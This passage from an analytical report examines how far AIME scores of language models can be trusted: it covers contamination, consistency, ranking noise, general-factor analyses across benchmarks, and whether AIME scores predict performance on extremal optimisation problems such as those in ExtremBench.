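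Balunovic and colleagues used human results to correct for differences in difficulty between years. If students at a given percentile scored 70% in 2025 and 75% in 2024, a model that scored 70% in 2025 should score about 75% on the 2024 papers. Many models scored higher than expected on AIME 2024, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, exceeded its expected score by about 40 points. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest whose problems are less likely to appear in training data.

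The method assumes that models and students find the same problems hard, which may not be true. For a model near 80%, the difference between two 30-problem papers has a standard error of about 10 points, so a single model's excess of 10 or 20 points could come from the choice of problems. Many models show the excess, but they all answered the same 60 problems, so their results are not fully independent evidence. Token limits could also add to the gap if models run out of tokens more often on the 2025 papers. These explanations do not easily account for an excess of 40 points, and the contrast with HMMT also favours contamination.

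Some training methods also raise scores on AIME 2024 much more than on AIME 2025. LIMR, a reinforcement learning method that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model from 20.7% to 30.7% on AIME 2024, but the model's AIME 2025 score fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Another method, Oat-Zero, gained 7.3 points on the 2024 papers and 0.1 on the 2025 ones. Such gaps could arise even if the training data did not contain the 2024 problems, because researchers who try many versions of a method and keep the one with the best AIME 2024 score will favour versions that happen to suit those 30 problems. Balunovic and colleagues count this kind of selection as contamination too.

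MathArena tests models within hours or days of a contest, which avoids most of these issues. But using an AI research tool, its team found that very similar problems were already online for eight problems from AIME 2025 and one from HMMT 2025. Most of the nine were among the easier problems, so the team thinks the effect on overall results was small.

### Altered problems

Another approach is to reword old problems without changing their answers. A model that can do the mathematics should still solve them, but one that has memorised the original text may not. *ThinkBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and the 30 from 2024.

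They made four new versions of each problem. One moves it to another setting, so that a question about two real numbers and their logarithms becomes one about the growth rates of two plant species. The other three add noise, such as typing errors, a random string of characters or an irrelevant statement like "true is true". Three undergraduates checked all the rewritten 2024 problems and found that the original answers still held. Each problem's altered score was

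½ × (result on the new setting + worst result on the three noisy versions)

Across 16 models, scores fell by an average of 24.9% on the older problems and 11.8% on those from 2024. These are relative falls, so a drop from 50% to 40% counts as 20%. Huang and colleagues conclude that some of the older problems had leaked into training data.

| Model | 1983–2023, original | 1983–2023, altered | 2024, original | 2024, altered |
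|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 74.2% | 65.9% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| o3-mini | 92.2% | 83.4% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 82.8% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 19.7% | 13.3% | 10.0% |

The averages exaggerate the effect. Mixtral-8x7B contributes a fall of 50% to the first average, but its score fell from only six of the 500 problems to the equivalent of three. Taking the worst of three results also lowers scores whether or not a model has memorised anything. If a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each noisy version, it solves all three only 51% of the time.

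The same rule applied to both sets, so the fact that scores fell less on the 2024 problems is more informative than the size of either fall. It is still weak evidence, because Huang and colleagues ran each test once. o1-preview's score on the 2024 papers fell by half a problem, and o1-mini scored slightly higher on the altered 2024 problems than on the originals. After the changes, the strongest models in the table kept about nine tenths of their scores on the older problems, so memorised wording can explain only a small part of their success.

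### Being right every time

ThinkBench's worst-of-three rule does not separate memorisation from inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured inconsistency directly, using 544 new prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form families of four closely related tasks.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the related prompts in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every family if a success in any of four tries was enough, so their lower scores came from inconsistency.

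The drop would probably be smaller on ordinary easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also favoured failures that would look absurd to a person. Visual perception, which AIME hardly tests, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

Two models with the same AIME average can still differ in the same way. For example, both might score about 97%, but one always fails the same problem and always solves the other 29, while the other has a 3% chance of failing any problem on each attempt. The second model gets a given problem right four times in a row only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. The difference matters to someone who needs dependable answers, and an evaluator who has already run the exam eight times could identify it from those answers.

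### Which errors change the order of models

A hard exam lowers nearly everyone's score, so it affects the ranking less than the scores. Wang found that models with similar overall accuracy tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Comparing two models question by question therefore removes much of the luck in the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models must score about 11 points apart for a clear result if we treat their scores as independent samples. Comparing them question by question and averaging over many runs reduces this to 2 to 4 points.

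Repeated runs are therefore more useful for comparing models than the table of standard errors suggests, because they average out the randomness in each model's answers. On MATH-500, Wang found that this randomness typically contributed more than twice as much to the standard error of the difference between two models' scores as the choice of questions did.

With 30 problems and one run each, an AIME comparison is still weak evidence that one model is better than another. If two models are equally good, each problem that only one of them solves is equally likely to have been solved by either. If there are five such problems, the probability that one model solves all five is 2 × (½)⁵ = 6%. Getting below the conventional 5% requires a gap of at least six problems, or 20 percentage points, with one model solving all six on which they differ.

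Balunovic and colleagues used a similar paired test, with four runs, to estimate the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold. Across four final-answer contests, GPT-5's range was 1 to 4, GPT OSS 120B's was 1 to 7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 12 to 17. These ranges separate the leaders from the middle of the field, but the leaders' ranges overlap too much to put them in order.

The choice of exam year affects some models more than others. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 44.7% on the 2024 exams and 34.7% on the 2026 exams, while OLMo-3-7B-Think went from 70.1% to 71.1%. The order stayed the same, but the gap grew from 25 points to 36. A change that large could reverse the order of two models with closer scores. Contamination might have raised Qwen3-1.7B's 2024 score, or the mix of topics in 2026 might have suited OLMo-3-7B-Think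 better.

Contamination reorders models when some have seen the problems and others have not, as QwQ-Preview-32B's excess of 40 points on AIME 2024 suggests. If every model gained equally, the scores would be too high but the ranking would not change. Evaluation settings can also reorder models when they affect some more than others. A token limit that cuts off every model's longest answers lowers all scores somewhat, but it lowers the score of a model that writes 30,000 tokens per problem far more than that of one that writes 5,000. Differences in temperature, prompt or provider are most likely to distort the ranking when a leaderboard combines scores from different developers, each of whom has chosen settings that suit their own model.

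When scores are near 100%, almost any of these errors is enough to change the ranking. In the final AIME ranking from Vals AI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 98.13%, just ahead of GPT-5.2 and Muse Spark, which both scored 96.88%. Gemini got 471 of 480 answers right, and the other two got 465. Its whole lead over GPT-5.2 could come from a single problem that Gemini always solved and GPT-5.2 missed in six of its eight runs.

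## Do models that score well on one benchmark score well on the others?

Only a few points separate the leading models on AIME, but most pairs of models are further apart. When the gap is large, the model that scores higher on AIME usually scores higher on other benchmarks too, including those with no mathematics.

For each pair of benchmarks in its public database, Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation across the models that had scores on both. The median correlation was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (or 15; Epoch AI gives both numbers). It then sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

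If scores on both benchmarks follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.79 means that the model ahead on one benchmark is also ahead on the other in about 80% of pairs of models. With a correlation of 0.68 the figure is about 75%, and with no correlation it is 50%. A mathematics score therefore predicts a model's rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark. Such scores have high predictive validity but low discriminant validity.

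### A mock AIME and a much harder test

Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* describes a set of 45 problems that students in an olympiad training programme wrote to imitate AIME. The problems are harder than MATH Level 5, the most difficult part of the MATH collection, and easier than FrontierMath, which has problems up to research level.

Epoch AI has published scores on both the mock AIME and FrontierMath for 43 configurations, each a model with a particular setting, such as how long it may reason. The models date from June 2024 to September 2025. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.89, which is strong evidence that AIME-type scores predict performance on harder mathematics. No configuration that scored below 60% on the mock AIME scored above 6% on FrontierMath, and GPT-5 at its high setting scored highest on both, with 91% and 27%.

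The agreement is much less even when the configurations are split into three groups by their mock AIME score.

| Mock AIME score | Configurations | FrontierMath score | Rank correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 29% | 15 | 0% to 4% | 0.69 |
| 31% to 58% | 14 | 0% to 6% | 0.08 |
| 62% to 91% | 14 | 3% to 27% | 0.82 |

In the middle group, mock AIME scores barely predict FrontierMath scores, partly because FrontierMath was too hard for these models. The models' FrontierMath scores are all within 6 points of each other, and Epoch AI's table rounds them to whole percentages, so a few lucky answers could reorder the group.

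Thinking longer can raise a model's AIME-type score a great deal with little or no gain on harder problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% on the mock AIME without extended thinking, and 47%, 53% and 58% with thinking limits of 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Its FrontierMath scores at the same four settings were 3%, 4%, 3% and 3%. With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 40% to 69% on the mock AIME, but only from 6% to 7% on FrontierMath. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, improved on both, from 36% to 78% on the mock AIME and from 5% to 10% on FrontierMath.

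The correlation of 0.82 in the top group depends partly on the GPT-5 family. Versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini took the top four places on FrontierMath, and without the group's five GPT-5 configurations the correlation is 0.68. Models with equal scores on the mock AIME also sometimes had very different scores on FrontierMath. Grok 3 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini each had a configuration that scored 78% on the mock AIME, and those configurations scored 6%, 10% and 19% on FrontierMath. All these figures are based on an early version of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now labels as old.

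### Components and factors

Dozens of benchmarks form hundreds of pairs, so researchers look for a few underlying dimensions that could account for all the correlations. They usually use principal component analysis or factor analysis.

Principal component analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analyst rescales each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate. The analyst then gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores. The first component is the weighted sum that spreads the models out as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Each later component is the weighted sum with the most spread among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components, until there are as many components as benchmarks.

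If every pair of p benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the total variance is

share = (1 + (p − 1) × r) ÷ p

The first principal component's share of the variance mostly reflects the average correlation between benchmarks, so a large share is not separate evidence that models that score well on one benchmark score well on the others. The share would be 1/12, or 8%, for twelve uncorrelated benchmarks, and (1 + 11 × 0.79) ÷ 12, or 81%, if every pair correlated at 0.79.

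Factor analysis makes a stronger assumption, that hidden abilities produce the scores. With a single ability f, a model's rescaled score on benchmark j is

zⱼ = λⱼ × f + eⱼ

The loading λⱼ measures how strongly the benchmark score depends on the ability. The term eⱼ covers everything else that affects the score, including random error and skills used only on this benchmark. Under this model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. If AIME had a loading of 0.9 and a coding test had a loading of 0.8, their correlation would be 0.72. The analyst looks for loadings that reproduce the observed correlations as closely as possible, and adds more factors if one factor can't reproduce them well. A general factor is one that accounts for most of the variation the benchmarks share.

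Random numbers also produce components of unequal size, so researchers need a rule for how many to keep. In a common method called parallel analysis, they generate many random tables the same size as the real one and keep only the components larger than the corresponding ones in nearly all of the random tables.

### One large dimension

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied these methods to the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same tests. The data, captured on July 6, 2026, covered 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks, though only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve. Among those 96, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, close to the 81% that the formula gives.

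Parallel analysis, which compares the components in the real scores with those in random tables, supported keeping one factor. If each benchmark contributes one unit of variance, the first component accounted for 9.53 of the twelve units, while 95% of random tables had a first component below 1.79. The second component accounted for only 0.91, less than the 1.57 that chance could produce. The twelve benchmarks include physics, science questions, coding and simulated office work, but no mathematics contest, so the result is only indirect evidence about AIME.

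*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a similar result for 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, as Zhu's did, so the study does not confirm Zhu's result fully independently.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to Epoch's own database of benchmark scores. All the benchmarks had positive weights on the first component, which explained about half of the variance. A mock AIME had the third-highest weight (0.28), just behind the science test GPQA Diamond (0.30) and the coding test Aider polyglot (0.29), so it was one of the benchmarks most typical of the whole collection. FrontierMath's main set had a weight of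 0.25, and its hardest part, Tier 4, had 0.19.

Many models in this data had scores on only some of the benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

### Deep or contingent

A general factor is a pattern in scores, and researchers disagree about its cause. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs its own work, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that are good at many things.

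If the deep view is right, better AIME scores should indicate progress even on mathematical tasks that nobody has thought to test. If the contingent view is right, they indicate progress only on tasks that developers have also worked on, and a new kind of mathematical problem might be hard even for a model with a near-perfect AIME score.

Psychologists have had the same argument about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes this well-established correlation from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. The correlation can also arise if tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills. In people, the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in test scores, less than in most studies of language models.

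### Models from different years differ on everything

The figure is higher partly because language models, unlike people, have been improving rapidly. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with scores from a long period will show high correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Its scores on METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any test would rank those two in the same order.

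Krakauer's results show how large this effect can be. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, with the most complete data for 19 models and five benchmarks. Those five are MATH, GPQA Diamond, the general knowledge test MMLU, the programming test HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of primary school word problems. Release date alone explained between 47% of the variance (for GSM8K) and 72% (for GPQA Diamond). Suppose two benchmarks had nothing in common except that scores on both rise over time. With those two percentages, they would still have a correlation of

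√(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58

To remove the effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line for each benchmark that predicts a model's score from its release date. The differences between the actual and predicted scores show whether a model did better or worse than expected for its date. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 for the raw scores to 0.71 for these differences, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Models that did better than expected on one benchmark therefore usually did so on the others, and release date does not fully explain the correlation. However, the sample of 19 models is very small.

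Zhu made a similar adjustment for release date with 96 configurations. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after the adjustment. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7 points, so it is unclear whether the adjustment made any real difference. Zhu also points out that adjusting for release date can remove real differences between models, because much of the improvement in later models comes from better data and training methods.

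The number of models matters as well as their dates. Epoch AI included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. With five models and no real relationship, a rank correlation of 0.7 or more occurs by chance about 12% of the time, so the median over many pairs is more reliable than the correlation for any one pair.

### Large models and small ones

Among models that anyone can download, size has an effect much like that of release date. Kearns used 4,395 such models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The data covered 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice puzzles such as spotting sarcasm or tracking objects as people swap them, and none of the tasks was competition mathematics.

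The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Two tasks about looking up details in lists had a correlation of 0.93, while a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars had a correlation of 0.11. To control for size, Kearns fitted a curve for each task that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, the values set during training. The differences between actual and predicted scores had an average correlation of 0.48 across tasks, and the correlations for a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative.

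This is good evidence that model size inflates the correlations between benchmarks, but that much of the agreement has other causes. Size explained only 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the task. Two models with the same number of parameters can have very different training data, which could make one better at nearly everything.

The evidence is weaker for Kearns's broader claim that the general factor is really a measure of model size. An ordinary factor analysis produced one factor with 72% of the shared variance, and size explained about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which corrects for size, the largest factor had only 41% of the shared variance. But that analysis also transforms the scores, stretching differences near the top and bottom of the scale. Transforming the scores without correcting for size gave almost the same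 result, with 41%, 37% and 14% for the three main factors. So the transformation, rather than the correction for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the same leaderboard. They compared six possible structures for the abilities behind those answers. The structure that best predicted held-out answers combined a general ability, shared across the benchmarks, with a separate ability for each benchmark. Larger models did better overall, but improvement with size on one benchmark sometimes came with worse performance on another.

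### What one number misses

The most relevant exception to the general pattern is Epoch AI's second component, on which agentic tasks and advanced mathematics have weights of opposite sign. Agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, require a model to take many steps with tools. The Agent Company, a simulated workplace, had a weight of 0.42 and the computer-use test OSWorld 0.35, while FrontierMath Tier 4 had −0.26. Two visual tests also had negative weights. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and o4-mini.

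Epoch AI considers this a small piece of evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. But the component was only borderline significant. The mock AIME was also not among the seven benchmarks that made up over 80% of its weight, so the split concerns very hard mathematics more than contest problems. The split describes models from 2024 and 2025, and it may not last, because developers can change their priorities.

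Epoch AI suggests a more direct test: finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores still follow the general factor. In a small example of this, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people, which were pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices, a search for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting game with changing rules. The combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks, as the deep view would predict. But scores on Raven's matrices presented as pictures had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. Ten models are too few to settle the question, but the result shows how a strong overall correlation can hide a skill that is barely correlated with the benchmark average.

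Zhu looked for patterns in benchmark scores that a single number per model would miss. He hid one benchmark, summarised each model's results on the other eleven, and used the summary to predict the hidden scores of models not used in the fitting. The main targets were four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores. Summarising them with three factors explained 80.8%, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance. The extra factors helped even more, on average, with the eight other benchmarks.

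This is compatible with the finding that only one factor was worth keeping, because the two tests set different standards. Parallel analysis keeps another factor only if it is larger than chance would produce, which is hard to show with 96 configurations, but a smaller factor can still improve predictions. The advantage of the extra factors appeared with linear models, which predicted best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees. Even where the extra factors helped, they explained less than four percentage points more than a plain average did.

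### A general factor that changes over time

The strength of the general factor may have changed over time. Krakauer grouped the models into four periods and repeated the analysis for each, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
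| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that in 2023 every developer was improving models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data, so all skills improved together. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, then improved much more at some tasks than at others. If that is right, AIME scores began to predict other skills less well at about the time developers began to advertise those scores.

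There are too few models to establish this. The last row includes only four, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. The correlations could also have fallen because, by late 2024, the best models scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks such as GSM8K. When scores bunch together, correlations fall even if the underlying skills are as closely linked as before.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data. In what remained, MATH had a correlation of 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K had a correlation of 0.53 with HumanEval and −0.80 with GPQA Diamond. MATH and GSM8K thus fell into different groups, with competition problems closer to graduate-level science than to school word problems. That would be an important finding about AIME-type skill if it held up in a larger sample. But in Krakauer's data the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond dropped from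 0.92 among models from the second period in the table to 0.13 among those from the third.

The negative correlations in this analysis are weak evidence of the specialisation that Krakauer sees beneath the general factor. After the first component was removed, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But that component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to roughly zero, and a model above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. With five benchmarks of equal variance, this alone gives an average correlation of −1/4.

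### Models close together

In the invented example of five models, leaving out the two weakest lowered the correlation between AIME scores and proof scores from 0.9 to 0.5. Statisticians call this effect range restriction and can calculate its size.

Suppose that scores on AIME and on another benchmark each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation r of 0.8. A model's expected score on the other benchmark is then 0.8 times its AIME score, and its actual score varies around that expectation with a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Now keep only a group of models whose AIME scores are u times as spread out as before. The differences that AIME predicts shrink with the group, but the variation around the prediction does not. The correlation within the group is

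r′ = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the spread shrinks to 0.3 of its original size, the correlation is 0.24 ÷ √(0.36 + 0.0576) = 0.37. The last column of the table gives the chance that two models from the group rank in the same order on both benchmarks, again assuming bell curves.

| Spread of AIME scores | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all models) | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 74% |
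| 0.5 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 54% |

The mock AIME scores of the 43 configurations in Epoch AI's data have a standard deviation of about 28 points, so 0.3 standard deviations is about 8 points. The leading models of 2026 score closer together than that on the real exam, which puts them near the bottom of the table.

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter around the line at every score, and benchmarks often violate these assumptions. FrontierMath scores, for example, are close together for weak models and spread out for strong ones, which helps to explain why their correlation with mock AIME scores was near zero in the middle group but high in the top group. A narrower range of AIME scores does not lower the correlation if the other benchmark separates the same models more sharply.

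### Noisy scores hide real links

Random error lowers correlations too, an effect known as attenuation. The reliability of a benchmark is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models. The observed correlation is

observed = true × √(reliability of one benchmark × reliability of the other)

Suppose two skills have a true correlation of 0.9, and their benchmarks have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The observed correlation will be 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.67, so an analyst might conclude that the skills are less closely related than they are.

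Reliability depends on which models are being compared. Suppose random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability is 400 ÷ (400 + 4) = 0.99. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the reliability is 9 ÷ (9 + 4) = 0.69. An exam can therefore rank the whole field reliably but be too noisy to rank the leading models, whose scores are closer together.

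The two effects compound. If the true correlation across all models is 0.9, it falls to 0.53 in a group whose spread of ability is 0.3 times as wide. If the benchmarks' reliabilities within that group are 0.8 and 0.7, the observed correlation is about 0.39.

A low correlation among leading models is therefore poor evidence that AIME and another benchmark test separate skills. Showing that they do requires a larger or more consistent difference than noise and a narrow range of scores could produce. The cause matters little to someone choosing a model, because a noisy score is no more useful than one that measures the wrong skill.

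### What a lead is worth

Under the same assumptions, we can use the gap between two models on AIME to predict the gap on another benchmark. If the correlation is r and one model leads another by d standard deviations on AIME, its expected lead on the other benchmark is r × d standard deviations, with a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − r²)). The table uses a correlation of 0.8, about the median that Epoch AI found within a category, and a standard deviation of 28 points.

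| Lead on the mock AIME | Chance of also leading on the other benchmark |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 54% |
| 14 points | 68% |
| 28 points | 83% |
| 56 points | 97% |

The general factor justifies a confident guess about models whose scores are far apart. If one model scored 30% on a benchmark and another scored 86%, we can expect from those scores alone that the second will be better at most other mathematics that existing benchmarks cover, and probably at coding too. That guess would usually be right whether the gap comes from a single deep ability, greater size or two more years of work by developers.

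The forecast is hardly better than chance when the lead is 3 points. A buyer who needs a model for a particular kind of mathematics would learn more from a test of that kind, even a fairly small one, if it clearly separates the candidates. Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time, which removes the advantage newer models have on nearly every benchmark.

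## Do strong AIME scores carry over to optimisation problems?

Optimisation means finding the best option under given conditions, such as the largest value of an expression or the cheapest set of delivery routes. It is a useful test of how well AIME scores predict other mathematical ability, because one study concluded that some models are strong at general contest mathematics but weak at optimisation, while others show the reverse.

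"Optimisation" covers several different tasks. In an extremal problem, a student may have to find the exact minimum of an expression by algebra. In numerical search, an engineer may need a hundred power settings that stay within a budget and come close to the best possible result. A logistics planner usually leaves the search to a program called a solver, and the difficult part is formulation, or turning a description in words into variables and constraints that the solver can process. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) also lists benchmarks for modelling separately from benchmarks for solving. Extremal problems are the closest to AIME, which includes a few.

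### Turning inequalities into extremal problems

*Max It or Miss It* (Gao and Han, 2025) introduced ExtremBench, a set of 93 extremal problems. They started with 100 exercises from Han's 2011 Chinese textbook on inequalities, which students use to prepare for the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad.

The exercises ask for proofs, which a simple program can't mark, so Gao and Han had Claude Opus 4.1 translate each one into English and rewrite it as a question with a single answer. If an exercise asked for a proof that A ≥ B, the new question asked for the minimum of A − B, with any constant moved to the other side. For example, "prove that 1/a + 1/b + 1/c ≥ 3 for positive a, b and c that add up to 3" would become "find the minimum of 1/a + 1/b + 1/c" under the same conditions. The researchers checked every conversion by hand and dropped seven problems where the two sides never become equal, because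 A − B then never reaches its limit. Of the remaining problems, 62 ask for a minimum and 31 for a maximum.

The example has a short solution. For any positive a,

1/a − (2 − a) = (a − 1)² ÷ a

The right-hand side is never negative, so 1/a is at least 2 − a. The same holds for b and c, and adding the three inequalities gives

1/a + 1/b + 1/c ≥ 6 − (a + b + c) = 3

The sum equals 3 at a = b = c = 1, so the minimum is 3. A full solution needs the inequality to show that the sum can't be smaller than 3, and the point (1, 1, 1) to show that it can equal 3. A model that only tries (1, 1, 1) and writes "3" gets the same mark as one that gives a full solution.

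Gao and Han tested 13 open-weight reasoning models and averaged three runs of each. They compared the results with scores on AIME25, the two AIME exams from 2025.

| Models | AIME25 | ExtremBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, high reasoning effort | above 90% | about 70% |
| Qwen3 Thinking models (4B, 30B and 235B) | "moderate" | 75% to 80% |
| Small DeepSeek-R1 models (1.5B to 14B) | 30% to 40% | 50% to 60% |

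They also found that Qwen3-14B did as well on ExtremBench as Qwen3-235B, which has about 17 times as many parameters. They conclude that solving extremal problems is "a distinct mathematical competency" that current benchmarks miss, and that it may depend more on training data or model design than on size.

### When the symmetric guess fails

In the example above, the three variables play the same role and the minimum occurs where they are equal. Setting all the variables equal is a sensible first guess in many inequality problems, but it can be wrong. Suppose a, b and c are nonnegative and add up to 3, and the task is to find the maximum of

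a²b + b²c + c²a

At (1, 1, 1) the value is 3. At (2, 1, 0) it is 4 + 0 + 0 = 4.

A quick check with calculus does not reveal the mistake. At (1, 1, 1) the expression grows at the same rate, 3, in each variable, so shifting a tiny amount from one variable to another barely changes its value, and the point looks like a possible maximum. The true maximum is at the edge of the permitted region, where one variable is zero.

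Proving that 4 can't be beaten takes a little more work. Replacing a with b, b with c and c with a leaves the expression unchanged, so we can assume that b is the middle value of the three. Then (b − a)(b − c) is zero or negative. Multiplying it by c and rearranging gives b²c + c²a ≤ abc + bc², and therefore

a²b + b²c + c²a ≤ a²b + abc + bc² ≤ b(a + c)² = b(3 − b)²

Finally, 4 − b(3 − b)² equals (4 − b)(1 − b)², which is never negative for b between 0 and 3.

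ExtremBench contains at least one problem of this kind. Among the five examples that Gao and Han print, one asks for the maximum of

(a + b + c) × (1/(bc + 1) + 1/(ca + 1) + 1/(ab + 1))

for a, b and c between 0 and 1. With equal variables, the best possible value is 4.5, at (1, 1, 1). The correct answer is 5, at (1, 1, 0). In the other four examples, however, setting the variables equal gives the correct answer. Five examples are too few to estimate the share in the whole benchmark, and Gao and Han do not report what score this guess alone would earn.

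The conversion also creates its own shortcut. If every term in the original inequality contains a variable, there is no constant to move, so the extreme value of A − B is 0 whenever equality is possible. Two of the five printed examples have the answer 0, and anyone who knew how Gao and Han made the problems could answer those two without doing any mathematics.

### Is finding extrema a separate skill?

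GPT-OSS scores above 90% on AIME25 and about 70% on ExtremBench, but this drop doesn't show that it is unusually weak at extremal problems, because ExtremBench may be harder for strong models. Evidence for a separate skill has to come from models that are strong on one test and weak on the other, as when GPT-OSS beats the Qwen3 Thinking models on AIME25 but loses to them on ExtremBench.

The lead on ExtremBench is 5 to 10 points, or about five to nine problems. By the same formula as for AIME, a score of 70% on 93 problems has a 95% interval of about 9 points either way. Comparing the models problem by problem could be more precise, but Gao and Han do not report such a comparison.

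Several other causes could produce a gap of this size. The textbook is in Chinese and Qwen3 comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the book may have been in its training data. That could have given Qwen3 an advantage, because the constant in the original inequality is often the answer to the converted problem. For example, "≥ 3" in the textbook gives a minimum of 3. Some conversion errors may also have survived the manual check. Math-Verify, the program that marked the answers by comparing mathematical expressions, may have misread one model family's way of writing answers more often than another's. There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations, but each would need to affect only a handful of problems to produce the gap.

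The DeepSeek-R1 models did badly on both tests, which is what we would expect if AIME scores do predict extremal problem-solving. Gao and Han give no correlation coefficient, and a strong overall correlation is compatible with the reversal they describe. Suppose that the four DeepSeek models take the last four places on both tests, that the two GPT-OSS models come first and second on AIME25 but sixth and seventh on ExtremBench, and that the seven Qwen3 models stay in the same order among themselves. The rank correlation would then be

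ρ = 1 − 6 × 70 ÷ (13 × 168) = 0.81

These ranks are invented, but the result is close to the median of 0.79 that Epoch AI found for benchmarks in the same category.

The scores are also closer together on ExtremBench than on AIME25. The DeepSeek models scored about 20 points higher on ExtremBench, while GPT-OSS scored at least 20 points lower. The spread may be smaller because many ExtremBench problems can be solved with a good guess, while nearly every model fails some others, either because they are hard or because the answer key is wrong. A smaller spread makes the ranking more sensitive to chance.

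The finding about model size is hard to interpret. The study's only 235B model is a Thinking model, and Gao and Han say the Thinking models were the strongest group, at 75% to 80%. If Qwen3-14B matched the 235B model, then it was also among the best, even though it is not one of those Thinking models. A single tie between two models is weak evidence that size doesn't matter.

Gao and Han originally extended their claim to MATH-500, but their chart compares ExtremBench only with AIME25. They mention only AIME25 in the abstract of the version accepted as a short paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. There appears to be no published replication on newer models.

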